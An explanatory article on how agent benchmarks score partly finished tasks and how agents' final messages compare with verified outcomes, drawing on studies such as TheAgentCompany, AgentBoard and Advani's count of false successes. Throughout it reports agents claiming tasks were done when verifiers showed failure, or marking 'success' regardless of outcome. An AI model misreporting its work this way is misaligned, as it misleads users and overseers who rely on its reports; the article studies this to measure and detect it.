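# Partial credit and completion claims on partly finished agent tasks

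## What a partial score and a completion claim each record

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a chat program, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. When an agent stops working, it normally sends a last message to whoever assigned the task, often saying that the task is done. Researchers who test agents check and score the work itself, and on long tasks many of them award points for the parts that came out right. The message can conflict with the score. An agent that got through most of a task and then said that it had finished has partly succeeded, but it has also told its user something that is, on at least one reading, untrue.

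One such run comes from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems). It simulates a software firm with internal websites and colleagues played by another language model, and gives agents 175 office tasks to do there. In one task, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex for help. It sensibly asked whom to introduce itself to next, and Alex named Chen Xinyi on the frontend team. The agent never contacted her, as a person would have done, and treated the task as accomplished.

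Xu and colleagues reasonably list this under a lack of social skills, but the run also raises the problem of how to record partly finished work. The agent asked the right question and got a usable answer. A checkpoint is an intermediate requirement that the testers check separately and that carries points. One covering the question to Alex would pass, and one covering the introduction to Chen Xinyi would fail, yet the agent judged that nothing remained to do.

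### How a run ends

A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops. Runs work in much the same way across developers. In Anthropic's agent software, as documented in *How the agent loop works*, the model first receives the instruction and a list of tools. It replies with text, tool requests, or both. The software executes the requests and returns the results, and the model replies again. This repeats until the model sends a reply with no tool request, which becomes the final message. In the documentation's example, an agent that has to fix some failing tests runs them and sees three failures, reads the relevant files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and then writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

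In OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run also stops when the agent gives a final answer with no more tool work. OpenHands, the agent software that Xu and colleagues used for most of their runs, now provides a tool named "finish" that only signals that the task or conversation is complete.

An ordinary run ends when the model decides to stop acting, and nobody has necessarily checked anything at that point. Anthropic's software lets developers attach code that validates the result when the agent finishes. If they attach none, the run closes without that check. The software then labels the run "success", which is easy to misread because the documentation defines it as meaning that Claude "finished the task normally". The other labels cover runs that reached a limit on turns or spending, or broke off because of an error. So the label separates runs that stopped by themselves from runs that were cut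 short, and an agent that forgot about Chen Xinyi could get it as easily as one that talked to her.

When an agent reaches its turn limit, Anthropic's software returns no final text. Such a run may have done nearly all of the work or nearly none, but it contains no completion claim that could be false. OpenAI distinguishes a run that fails at a limit from one that pauses for a person's approval, which the developer should later resume from where it stopped.

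### What the verifier checks

A verifier is the program, or occasionally the model, that checks the final state of the work. It is necessary because a run's transcript and its outcome can differ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript as the complete record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome as the state of the environment when the run is over. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

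*ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate the parts of a computer interface, pairs each task with a verifier, a program that checks the committed end state. Opening the right menu and drafting the right selection earn no credit if the task also requires the agent to press a button such as Save or Confirm and the agent doesn't press it. A person watching the screen might say that the agent had nearly finished, but the run has not met the verifier's condition.

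TheAgentCompany scores more generously and verifies each checkpoint separately. In one task, the agent sets up a database server. Downloading the code earns 1 point, building the program from it earns 3, and getting the server to answer requests earns 2. Most of the verifiers are short Python functions that check files, the state of the company's websites or messages to colleagues. Some also check how the agent reached the result, for instance which pages it visited. For 51 of the 175 tasks, the benchmark also uses a language model as a grader, mostly where the work is loosely structured text that a simple program cannot judge.

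The points then add up to a partial score, which here means any score between 0 and 1 that credits unfinished work. Benchmarks calculate it with different formulas, some much harsher than others. The simplest measure is fractional progress, the points earned divided by the points available on one run. A run reaches full completion when every checkpoint or required test passes.

Anthropic's engineers recommend building partial credit into tasks that have several components. They give the example of two customer-support agents that both fail to issue a refund. One identifies the problem and verifies the customer before failing, while the other fails immediately. Scoring both zero would hide a difference that anyone trying to improve the agents would want to know about.

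### The agent's last message is a separate record

A completion claim is the agent's statement, in its last message or in a status field, that the task is done. The claim is false when the verified outcome contradicts it. Evaluators usually record the claim and the score separately and compare them afterwards.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, did this on two benchmarks where the claim takes different forms. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer-service conversations, so the claim is a statement to the customer, such as that a refund has gone through when the database shows none. Advani sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs using two lists of phrases, one typical of completion and the other of admitting failure or handing the customer to a human. By this method, 616 messages asserted completion, 753 were honest about the failure, and 361 matched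 both lists or neither. Phrase lists are crude, but on a sample of 200 messages from the first two groups they agreed with human readers 91.5% of the time.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write either "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish, so their claims can be read without interpreting prose. Separate tests check whether the apps ended up in the right state. Of 1,879 failed runs with an informative status, 1,425 (about 76%) were marked "success". Advani left out two of the four agent designs in the data because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened. Their status gives no information about the work, even though a user who sees it will naturally take it as a report.

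More recently, *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, found the same gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ended 82.1% of its failed attempts with a completion claim, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in 70.9% of its failed attempts.

Agents claim success on failed work partly because they write their messages without knowing the score. None of the setups tested in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models work with the software that surrounds them, showed the agent the criterion for accepting or rejecting its work, so each agent had to invent its own check. Of 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. Some of these agents presumably made a kind of honest mistake by believing the result of a check that was too weak. Three of them, however, had noticed a discrepancy and attributed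 it to something outside the work they were delivering, such as a defect in their own test code.

Ignorance of the score only partly explains false completion claims. On 23 of its tasks, *RUIBench* gave a fresh model only the last images that the original agent had already received. From these, the fresh model recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents often already had evidence of failure when they claimed success, and they made most of these claims without looking at the scene again.

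In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can accurately report an unfinished task, or finish a task and misdescribe what it did. They study the report itself because developers who hand off a long job seldom follow each step and often rely mainly on the report to learn what happened. They annotated 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. That figure covers every kind of inaccurate claim about the work, including wrong technical explanations, so it is not a rate of false completion claims.

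Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, go further and set the outcome aside. They asked agents to review collections of files and compared each final response with the agent's transcript. They counted an overclaim when the response claimed a complete review but the transcript showed that the agent had not opened every file, regardless of the review's quality. So a final message can be compared with the state of the finished work, as Advani does, or with the record of what the agent did. The two comparisons will agree on most runs, but they can differ, most obviously when an agent did everything it reported and still got the wrong result.

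### Seven points out of ten

In an invented example, an agent has to prepare a budget spreadsheet. It must get figures from two colleagues, fill in the spreadsheet, save it to a shared drive and get the finance director's approval. The testers have split the task into five checkpoints worth 10 points in total, and the verifier returns the following.

| Checkpoint | Points available | Result | Points earned |
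|---|---|---|---|
| Get the figures from the first colleague | 1 | pass | 1 |
| Get the figures from the second colleague | 2 | pass | 2 |
| Fill in the spreadsheet | 2 | pass | 2 |
| Save it to the shared drive | 2 | pass | 2 |
| Obtain the finance director's approval | 3 | fail | 0 |

The agent's last message is "Done."

Fractional progress on this run is 7/10, or 0.7. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the run would get a 0, and the agent's claim that it finished would be false. Both of Advani's comparisons work this way, because each relies on a pass-or-fail verdict. A partial score is harder to compare with the claim, because "done" is a yes-or-no statement and 0.7 measures how much of the task was finished.

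The score alone is not enough to judge the agent's message, because agents with the same 0.7 can send very different messages. The agent might have written that the spreadsheet is on the shared drive and that the director has not yet approved it. It would still have earned 7 points, and its user would have known exactly what was missing. Or it might have hit its turn limit just after saving the file and claimed nothing, also with 7 points. Only the agent that wrote "Done." gave its user a reason to send an unapproved budget on to the next person. Still, most of what that user asked for exists and is correct, which would not be true if the agent had stopped after the first colleague and written the same word.

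People who build and study these tests tend to take one of three views on how to judge a yes-or-no completion claim against a fractional score. On the strict view, "Done" means that all five checkpoints pass, so the claim is false whether the agent missed only the approval or everything except the first set of figures. Others hold that closeness to completion matters, so "Done" is a smaller error at 0.7 than at 0.1, and perhaps no error worth counting at a score near enough to 1. A third group would ignore the score and judge the wording of the report, checking what the agent told its user about the approval and whether that was true.

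## How partial scores are calculated and what they measure

The run with the unapproved budget has already received scores of 0 and 0.7. Other published formulas would give it 0.35 or 0.8, and one recent method could give it a 1. Anyone judging whether the agent's "Done." was nearly true or plainly false therefore needs to know which formula produced the score and what the testers looked at before they applied it.

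### Points and a bonus for finishing

Xu and colleagues wrote the checkpoints in TheAgentCompany in plain English while designing each task, and gave each one points according to its importance to the task. A checkpoint usually tests whether the agent took a required action, produced correct data, or dealt properly with a colleague. In one finance task, the agent fills in a section of a US tax form. Getting all 16 questions right is worth 5 points, and asking the finance director about two ambiguous ones is worth 3. In a project-management task, the agent earns 1 point out of 5 just for opening the right page of the planning software.

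These weights are judgments, and they determine what a partial score means. If the verifier applies the checkpoint as written, an agent that consults the finance director and answers 15 of the 16 questions correctly earns 3 of the 8 points, the same as an agent that consults the director and leaves the form blank.

A team of twenty students, software engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours building the tasks. Whoever built a task had to show with screenshots that its verifier worked and that a successful run could get full marks, and the lead authors reviewed the code. At the end, someone who had not built the tasks checked that all the point values were consistent and reasonably matched the importance of each step. These checks should catch careless point values, but they can't show that a manager in a real firm would have chosen the same ones.

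On tasks that use a language model as grader, the verifier first looks for expected keywords and consults the model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) only as a fallback. Xu and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for an analysis of the model's errors, but the appendix gives no error rate. They defend the arrangement there by pointing out that the model mostly does simple extraction and classification, and that three to five contributors reviewed and tested the verifiers. They add that the scoring restores full credit when a sound final result lost points because a verifier misjudged an intermediate step. They conclude that the main concerns about model judges "should be dismissed", but these arguments don't support so strong a conclusion.

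The points go into the following formula:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

Half of the score is fractional progress. The other half is a bonus that only fully completed runs receive, because Xu and colleagues wanted to credit progress while still strongly rewarding completion. A finished run therefore scores 1, while an unfinished run always scores below 0.5. An uncorrected wrong verdict on a single checkpoint can lower a run's score from 1 to less than 0.5, so a measured error rate for the model verifier would have been useful.

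Xu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to close a sprint, a short fixed period of software work. The agent moved the unfinished issues to the next sprint (2 points of 2) and notified the people responsible for them (1 of 1). It downloaded the code but failed to run a script that measures test coverage (1 of 2). It did not write and share the summary report (0 of 2) or revise it after feedback (0 of 1). The total was 4 of 8, so fractional progress was 0.5 and the partial score was 0.25. A reader who saw only the 0.25 could easily think the agent had done a quarter of the work.

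The best result in the paper is from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Under the scoring formula, these results imply average progress of about 48% across all tasks and about 26% on the tasks it did not finish. Google has released several stronger models since Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025, so these figures are out of date.

### The closest the agent came

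*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a rather different measure, the progress rate. The benchmark covers nine kinds of text-based task, including household chores in a simulated home, adventure games, online shopping and spreadsheet work. Ma and colleagues added the progress rate because many models of the time finished almost none of these tasks, which made their success rates hard to tell apart. Llama2-13b succeeded on 2.1% of tasks and Mistral-7b on 3.9%, while their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%.

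They calculate it after every step of a run, and they use two formulas. The simpler one is for tasks in which a program can compare the current state directly with the goal:

progress rate after step t = the maximum, over all steps i up to t, of f(sᵢ, g)

Here g is the goal and sᵢ is the state of the environment after step i. The function f measures how similar the two are, from 0 to 1. In the spreadsheet tasks, for instance, it measures how well the cells of the agent's table match those of the correct table.

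In many other tasks, a half-finished state does not resemble the goal in any way that a program could measure. Ma and colleagues split the goal of such a task into K subgoals, g₁ to g_K, and the program checks which of them the current state meets:

progress rate after step t = the maximum, over all steps i up to t, of (1/K) × Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

In this formula, f is 1 if the state matches the subgoal and 0 otherwise. For the task "put a clean egg in microwave", the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg out, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. When GPT-4 opened the fridge at step 2, its progress rate rose from 0 to 0.25. The subgoals have equal weight, so opening the fridge counts as much as cleaning the egg.

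Both formulas take a maximum over all the states the agent has reached, so the progress rate never falls during a run. Suppose the agent with the budget had deleted its spreadsheet just before it stopped. A verifier that checks the final state would fail the checkpoints for filling in and saving the spreadsheet, and fractional progress would drop from 0.7 to 0.3. The progress rate would not change. This makes it a reasonable measure of what a model is able to do, but a poor record of what the user received, which is what a completion claim is about.

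Ma and colleagues checked the progress rate against human judgment using 60 runs on each of eight tasks, produced by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-67b. Four people rated the progress in each run as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between their average rating and the progress rate was above 0.95 on every task. But the raters were co-authors of the paper and probably shared the idea of progress behind the subgoals. A high correlation also shows only that the two measures rise and fall together, not that a progress rate of 0.6 means the same thing on different tasks.

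The published results suggest that an agent can earn more than half of the partial credit on shopping tasks without being very good at them. Llama2-13b had a progress rate of 63.5% and a success rate of 10.8% on these tasks, while the much stronger GPT-4 had 76.5% and 39.0%. In a set of simulated science experiments, Llama2-13b had a progress rate of 1.1%.

The two measures can also rank models differently. On tasks that involve querying databases, CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (60.0% against 52.5%) but a lower success rate (13.3% against 25.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the action "finish", which was required for a run to count as a success. They count this in favor of the progress rate, which is less sensitive to such habits. CodeLlama-34b often did much of the work without declaring the task finished,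 the opposite error from that of the agent that never spoke to Chen Xinyi, which declared its task finished too early.

The budget run, which lacked only the approval, gets these scores:

| Way of scoring | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full completion | one checkpoint failed | 0 |
| Partial score of Xu and colleagues | 0.5 × 7/10 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.35 |
| Fractional progress | 7/10 | 0.7 |
| Equally weighted subgoals, as in Ma and colleagues | 4/5 | 0.8 |

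Equal weighting gives this run a higher score than points do, because the testers assigned the most points to the checkpoint it failed. An equally weighted score also depends on how finely the testers divide the work. If they split "fill in the spreadsheet" into four subgoals, one for each quarter of the year, the run would pass 7 of 8 subgoals and score 0.875, even though the agent had done no more work.

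### Whether one failure should cancel the rest

Averaging checkpoints assumes that each part is useful by itself, which is often untrue. A budget built on the wrong figures is of little use even if the agent saved it in the right place. Newer benchmarks deal with this in different ways.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 simulated websites, lets testers mark one checkpoint as a prerequisite of another. If the prerequisite fails, everything that depends on it fails too. The partial score is the number of checkpoints passed divided by the total. The budget run would score 0.8, because the approval comes last and no other checkpoint depends on it. The rule makes a difference when the failure comes early. If the agent had got the wrong figures from the first colleague, the spreadsheet would be wrong, and the save and the approval would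 also fail. Only the request to the second colleague would pass, for a score of 0.2. Without the dependencies, saving the file would also earn credit, and the score would be 0.4.

Unlike Xu and colleagues, Kerboua and colleagues measured how often their model verifier is right. They had people label every checkpoint in 300 runs, and the model they chose agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time. The runs had between two and three checkpoints on average, so one wrong verdict can change a partial score by a third or a half.

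In the results from November 2026, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 share the highest success rate, 62.3%. Their average partial scores are 75.0% and 73.5%, respectively. Among the five coding agents that Kerboua and colleagues analyzed, 375 of 633 failed runs earned some partial credit. In one failed run, an agent collected the details for a sales order and prepared it, but reached its 50-step limit while the screen still read "Not Saved." In another, Codex wrote six files on its own machine but did not get all of them into the file-sharing application where the user wanted them. It said in its final answer that one was missing, but the formula for partial scores does not take this into account.

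*Mind2Web 2* takes a harsher approach. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) is a benchmark of 130 long web searches, such as finding five pieces of furniture that fit a budget. Its testers break each task down into a tree of criteria, with about 50 entries on average, and mark each one as critical or non-critical. The score of an entry follows from the entries below it:

- If any critical entry below it scores less than 1, it scores 0.
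- If all the critical entries below it score 1 and there are also non-critical ones, it scores the average of the non-critical ones.
- If all the entries below it are critical and score 1, it scores 1.

In the furniture task, the testers assess each piece independently and treat the budget as critical. An agent that finds four suitable pieces within the budget can score 0.8, but one that finds all five and overspends scores 0. The designers reason that critical criteria are basic constraints, so meeting them doesn't count as progress, but progress on the other criteria is only meaningful if they are met. They also mark some criteria as sequential. When the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the email address.

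The average leaves out critical checkpoints, so the budget run's score depends almost entirely on how the testers label each one. The run scores 0 if the approval is critical, and also if the approval is the only non-critical checkpoint, because the average then covers a single failed checkpoint. It scores 0.8 only if all five are non-critical. Benchmark designers still use the rule, most recently in *CAP* (2026), which tests agents on work that spans several websites.

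Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, object that this rule often gives no credit for real progress. Their benchmark consists of 120 tasks in PowerPoint. In one of them, an agent had to add an element named vCPU4 to a slide. It drew the circle for the element, but put it in the wrong place and did not update a related diagram. Under the *Mind2Web 2* rule this attempt would get 0, which they consider wrong. They want a score of 0 to mean that the agent achieved nothing relevant to the task. Their replacement, for an entry with both kinds of criteria below it, is:

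score = the larger of 0 and (average of critical criteria − 0.3 × (1 − average of non-critical criteria))

An entry's score is the plain average of the criteria below it if they are all of the same kind. Critical criteria thus earn partial credit, and failures on non-critical ones, such as careless formatting, can lower the score by at most 0.3. The budget run would score 0.8 if all five checkpoints were critical and 0.7 if only the approval were non-critical. It would score 0 only if the approval were the sole critical checkpoint.

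Gandhi and colleagues tested their scoring on 30 tasks. For each task, annotators produced two to four finished files, aiming at no progress, some progress, significant progress or a perfect result. The correlation between the scores and the intended levels (Kendall's tau) was 0.77, where 1 would mean the scores always put the files in the intended order. These files are probably easier to rank than those real agents leave behind, because the annotators made them to represent distinct levels. In the benchmark itself, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45% of the tasks and had an average score of 57%.

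An agent can also earn credit for earlier steps by passing the final one. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, extended TheAgentCompany with 12 finance tasks and gave some of them "make-good" credit. If the final checkpoint passes, the agent also gets the points for earlier checkpoints that the final result implies. For example, a correct report on a client's taxes shows that the agent read the client's files, even if the verifier found no record of this in the transcript. The budget run gains no points this way, because its final checkpoint failed. The inference is sensible when the final result could not be right without the earlier steps, but it would be less sensible for an approval, because a finance director can approve a budget without checking where the figures came from.

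Milsom also criticizes the original benchmark's checkpoints. Some awarded points on weak evidence, such as the existence of a file or a keyword in the transcript, and others were so large that the score could not be used to locate a failure. The new tasks have three to five small checkpoints each. Milsom found that the same GPT-4o agent passed 14.8% of checkpoints on 12 finance tasks from TheAgentCompany and 49.0% on the new tasks. Milsom attributes the rise to better checkpoints rather than easier tasks, but the two sets contain different tasks, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The agent fully completed none of the old tasks and only two of the new ones, so nearly all of the apparent improvement is in partial credit.

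### Scoring runs from their logs

Writing checkpoints for each task takes a lot of work, and many existing benchmarks have only a pass-or-fail verifier. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) presents a way to add partial scores to such benchmarks from the logs of past runs. It mainly uses SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks that tests whether agents do better with "skills", which are packaged instructions for carrying out a procedure.

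People first wrote general rules for what makes a good checklist item. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then applied these rules to each task's instruction and official verifier, producing 713 items, typically about eight per task. It had no access to any runs, so it could not tailor a checklist to what a particular agent had done. Each item must quote the task instruction word for word, and a program rejects any item whose quotation does not appear there.

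Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the log of a run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". It may rely only on tool outputs and file contents that appear in the log. The agent's statements about its own work do not count as evidence, so an agent cannot raise its score by writing "Done." The judge abstains when the log does not contain enough evidence either way. The score is:

score = items marked "yes" / (items marked "yes" + items marked "no")

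The calculation leaves out items on which the judge abstains, which is how the budget run could get a 1. If the log shows that the agent never contacted the finance director, the judge marks the approval "no" and the score is 4/5, or 0.8. But if the log breaks off before the director's reply, the judge abstains on the approval and the score is 4/4, or 1. To guard against misreading such cases, Qin and colleagues also report the share of items the judge could decide, which here would be 80%.

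They considered counting abstentions as failures. In their data, that would have widened the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445, making the method look better. They decided against it because missing evidence does not show that the agent failed. The decision seems right, but it means a run can score high either because it went well or because its log contains little evidence.

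A complete log can also be misleading. Three runs of one SkillsBench task, an analysis of sales data, all failed the official verifier. According to their logs, they had met three, five and nine of the nine checklist items. The third run would score 9/9 from its log alone, but the verifier rejected the file the agent had saved.

Qin and colleagues therefore calculate a second version of the score, in which a program adds the official verdict to the checklist as one more item after the judge has finished. The three runs then score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and no failed run can reach 1. If the verdict is a pass, the program also changes every item that the official tests cover to "yes". The second version agrees better with the official verdict because it contains the verdict, so whether the method provides new information has to be tested on the version that uses only the log.

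For that test, Qin and colleagues compared the checklist with a simpler method, in which the same model reads the whole log and gives it a single score from 0 to 10. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing run, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The checklist reached 0.689 and the single score 0.619. In a direct comparison on the same runs, the checklist's advantage was 0.056, somewhat less than the gap between those two figures, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.118. The checklist is probably better, but the data do not quite rule out the possibility that the two methods are equally good. An AUC of 0.689 is also modest. When Qin and colleagues counted a run as flawless if the judge had not marked any item "no", this label matched the official verdict in only 66.4%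 of 4,455 runs.

The log-only score is more useful for comparing runs that have the same verdict. Qin and colleagues matched runs that differed only in whether the agent had access to a skill. In 879 pairs, both runs failed, so a pass-or-fail score shows no effect of the skill. The checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Scoring the same runs repeatedly gave much smaller differences, so the changes are unlikely to be noise from the judge. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge had a larger effect, and the two models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.615. Qin and colleagues recommend the method for evaluation but warn against using it to train agents without further study.

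They also asked five annotators to assess 96 runs from 12 tasks. When the annotators compared two runs of the same task, the checklist score matched their preference 73.0% of the time, against 61.3% for the single overall score. But the annotators did not agree very well with one another about how much progress a run had made. Their agreement was 0.466, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This is much lower than the near-perfect correlations that Ma and colleagues reported, although correlation and agreement are different statistics. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since Ma and colleagues had given each one a short, fixed sequence of subgoals, whereas these annotators had to judge progress for themselves from logs of agents at work. On the 12 individual checklist items that two annotators both assessed, they agreed every time. This suggests that specific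 requirements are easier to judge than overall progress, though 12 items is a very small sample.

The annotators, who did not know which runs had passed, gave passing runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 for progress and failing runs 7.88. A failed run therefore typically looks almost as good as a successful one to someone who reads only the log. Qin and colleagues conclude that the log does not always show the final state of the work, which the official verifier can inspect directly.

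How much a judge can tell from a log varies with the kind of task. Qin and colleagues applied the method unchanged to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and compared a passing and a failing run of each task. Of the 69 pairs that the judge could score, the passing run scored higher in 40, the two tied in 27, and the failing run scored higher in 2. In one failing run, the agent had to package a small piece of software and make it available from a server. It got the package name, version, import and function right but never built the package or started the server. It scored 4/6, or 0.67, which seems a fair description of what it had done.

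On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs in existing software, the method usually could not distinguish between the two runs in a pair. The judge abstained on 42.1% of the checklist items, and the runs tied in 58 of 74 pairs. In one pair, which concerned a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, both agents said they were done, and both runs met all three checklist items and scored 1.00. The official tests showed that one of the fixes did not work, which a reader could not have learned by checking the logs against that checklist.

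## The view that any completion claim short of full completion is false

On the strictest of the three views, "Done." is true only if the task is fully complete, so the budget agent's 0.7 makes no difference. There is a good case for this rule, though many evaluators apply it without arguing for it, partly because many verifiers return only pass or fail.

### Why "done" should mean all of it

On this view, "done" describes the whole task, so one missing part makes it false, just as "I have paid all the bills" is false if one bill is still outstanding. An agent that has paid four of the five bills could say that instead. An agent also cannot infer that the whole task is finished just because each of its actions worked. In *RUIBench*, telling robot-operating agents whenever an action had failed reduced the share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic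 retries brought it down to 75.0% but did not help the agents finish more tasks.

Many tasks are also worth nothing until the last step. Advani describes an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of one. Even if this agent had taken most of the steps, by verifying the customer's identity, finding the reservation and calculating the right amount, the customer would still have no money. Anthropic's engineers wanted partial credit for a support agent that got this far, but their reason was that developers need to know where agents fail, which is of no use to the customer.

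Some scoring schemes that otherwise give partial credit take account of this. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, failing a mandatory requirement sets the score to zero. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a similar rule for training coding agents:

score = (1 if every test of the software's existing behavior passes, otherwise 0) × (requested checks satisfied / requested checks)

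A run that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25. A run that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests scores 0, because the agent has damaged something that worked before.

Not every task is like this. Someone who asked for five pieces of furniture can use the four that the agent found, and the budget spreadsheet is useful before anyone approves it. So this argument alone does not justify a strict rule for all tasks. A defender of the rule can reply that the user still needs to know what is unfinished. The user of the budget agent may know that the approval is what matters, but cannot tell from "Done." that it is missing.

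This raises the worry that people stop checking once an agent tells them the work is finished. Advani argues that this makes a false claim more dangerous than a crash or a refusal, because customers believe the problem is fixed while their orders stay open. This is plausible and fits Yang and colleagues' observation that developers often rely mainly on an agent's report. But Advani studied agents, not users, and the customers in tau2-bench are simulated, so the study gives no estimate of how often real people stop checking.

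Finally, a strict rule stops developers from choosing a convenient pass mark. If "Done." can be true at 0.9, someone has to explain why it is not true at 0.8, and a developer could pick whichever mark makes its own agent look best. The budget run scores 0.35, 0.7 or 0.8 depending on the formula, so with a pass mark of 0.75 the same message would be true under one formula and false under the other two. Testers still have to judge which requirements to include under any rule about claims, but how they weight or divide the checkpoints doesn't affect whether a task is fully complete.

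### Two versions of the rule

Benchmarks differ in what they count as complete. *OpenApps* (2025), which tests agents on simulated apps, gives credit only if the whole state of the app matches the target. This rule is meant to catch agents that make the requested change but also do something harmful, such as buying a flight and sending the credit card details to a third party. Under this rule, an agent that does everything requested can still make a false completion claim if it also makes other changes to the app.

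Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, define a narrower category. They converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and classified the reasons why agents failed. Their "False Success Claim" has three parts:

- The agent saw positive evidence for its work, such as a passing check that it had written itself.
- It declared the task complete, or stopped confidently after delivering the work.
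- The verifier gave a reward of 0.

The first condition excludes many claims that are false under the strict view. If the agent ran no real check, Shi and colleagues call the failure an "Unverified Claim". If it ran tests that came with the task, and these passed while the hidden tests failed, they call it a "Hidden-Test Regression". An agent that saw its own check fail but still declared success also falls outside the category, although its claim is arguably the worst. The third condition is unclear for benchmarks that return fractions. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems in their collection, gives credit for each correct step, so a completion claim on a run that scored 0.5 would not meet the condition if "reward 0" is read literally.

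Shi and colleagues do not report how common False Success Claims are. They used a language model to classify about 6,000 failed runs, but its labels for this category did not agree well enough with those of human annotators, so they merged this category with five other categories into "Others". "Others" covers 17% to 24% of the failed runs, depending on the agent.

### Advani's count of false successes

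Advani provides the most direct measurement. The study's tau2-bench portion covers 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 8,146 passed, meaning the database ended in the expected state. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its closing message matched a list of completion phrases, such as "successfully", "all set" and "has been", but not a list of admissions, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed".

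For AppWorld, Advani used the status that each agent had written. The results, as shares of failed runs, were:

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld, runs with a status claim | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | none |

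These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. The 616 false successes in tau2-bench are 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs. In AppWorld, the two agent designs that Advani analyzed also produced 1,042 runs that stopped without writing any status. If all of these were failures, false successes would make up about 49% of failures instead of 75.8%. But when these agents wrote "success", they were wrong 1,425 times out of 2,014, so a user who relied on that status would have been misled 71% of the time.

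In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and can see whether a fix has worked. Agents may make fewer false claims when the other party can check them, but Advani rightly treats this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of this kind and produced only 15 false successes.

In tau2-bench, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. In its reasoning, the Alibaba model usually did not check the database. It explained why the requested action should have worked and then told the customer that it had. The two Anthropic models were between 30% and 35%. In AppWorld, where the models date from 2023 and 2024, the range was 67% to 89%. Developers have since replaced most of these models, though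 the *RUIBench* results from November 2026 suggest that the problem persists.

In AppWorld, false claims were more common on easy tasks (88.2% of failures where the agent reported a status) than on the hardest ones (70.1%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 app calls on average, against 37 for those that admitted failure. The agents that made false claims seem to have stopped looking too early.

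Advani also tested whether another language model could catch the false claims. Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a sample of tau2-bench runs with several sets of instructions. Their AUC for telling false successes from real ones never exceeded 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5). Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, did not help.

The judges apparently trusted the agents' tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that ended in confident language 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that ended in an admission of failure, whatever the outcome. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did much better, with an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were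 false alarms, so it could not replace the reviewers.

Advani reports that judges failed in AppWorld too, with a best AUC of 0.54, but this is much weaker evidence. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the sample contained only false successes and honest failures, so the right answer was always "no". A perfect judge would have rated the two groups alike and scored an AUC of about 0.5.

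### One check short

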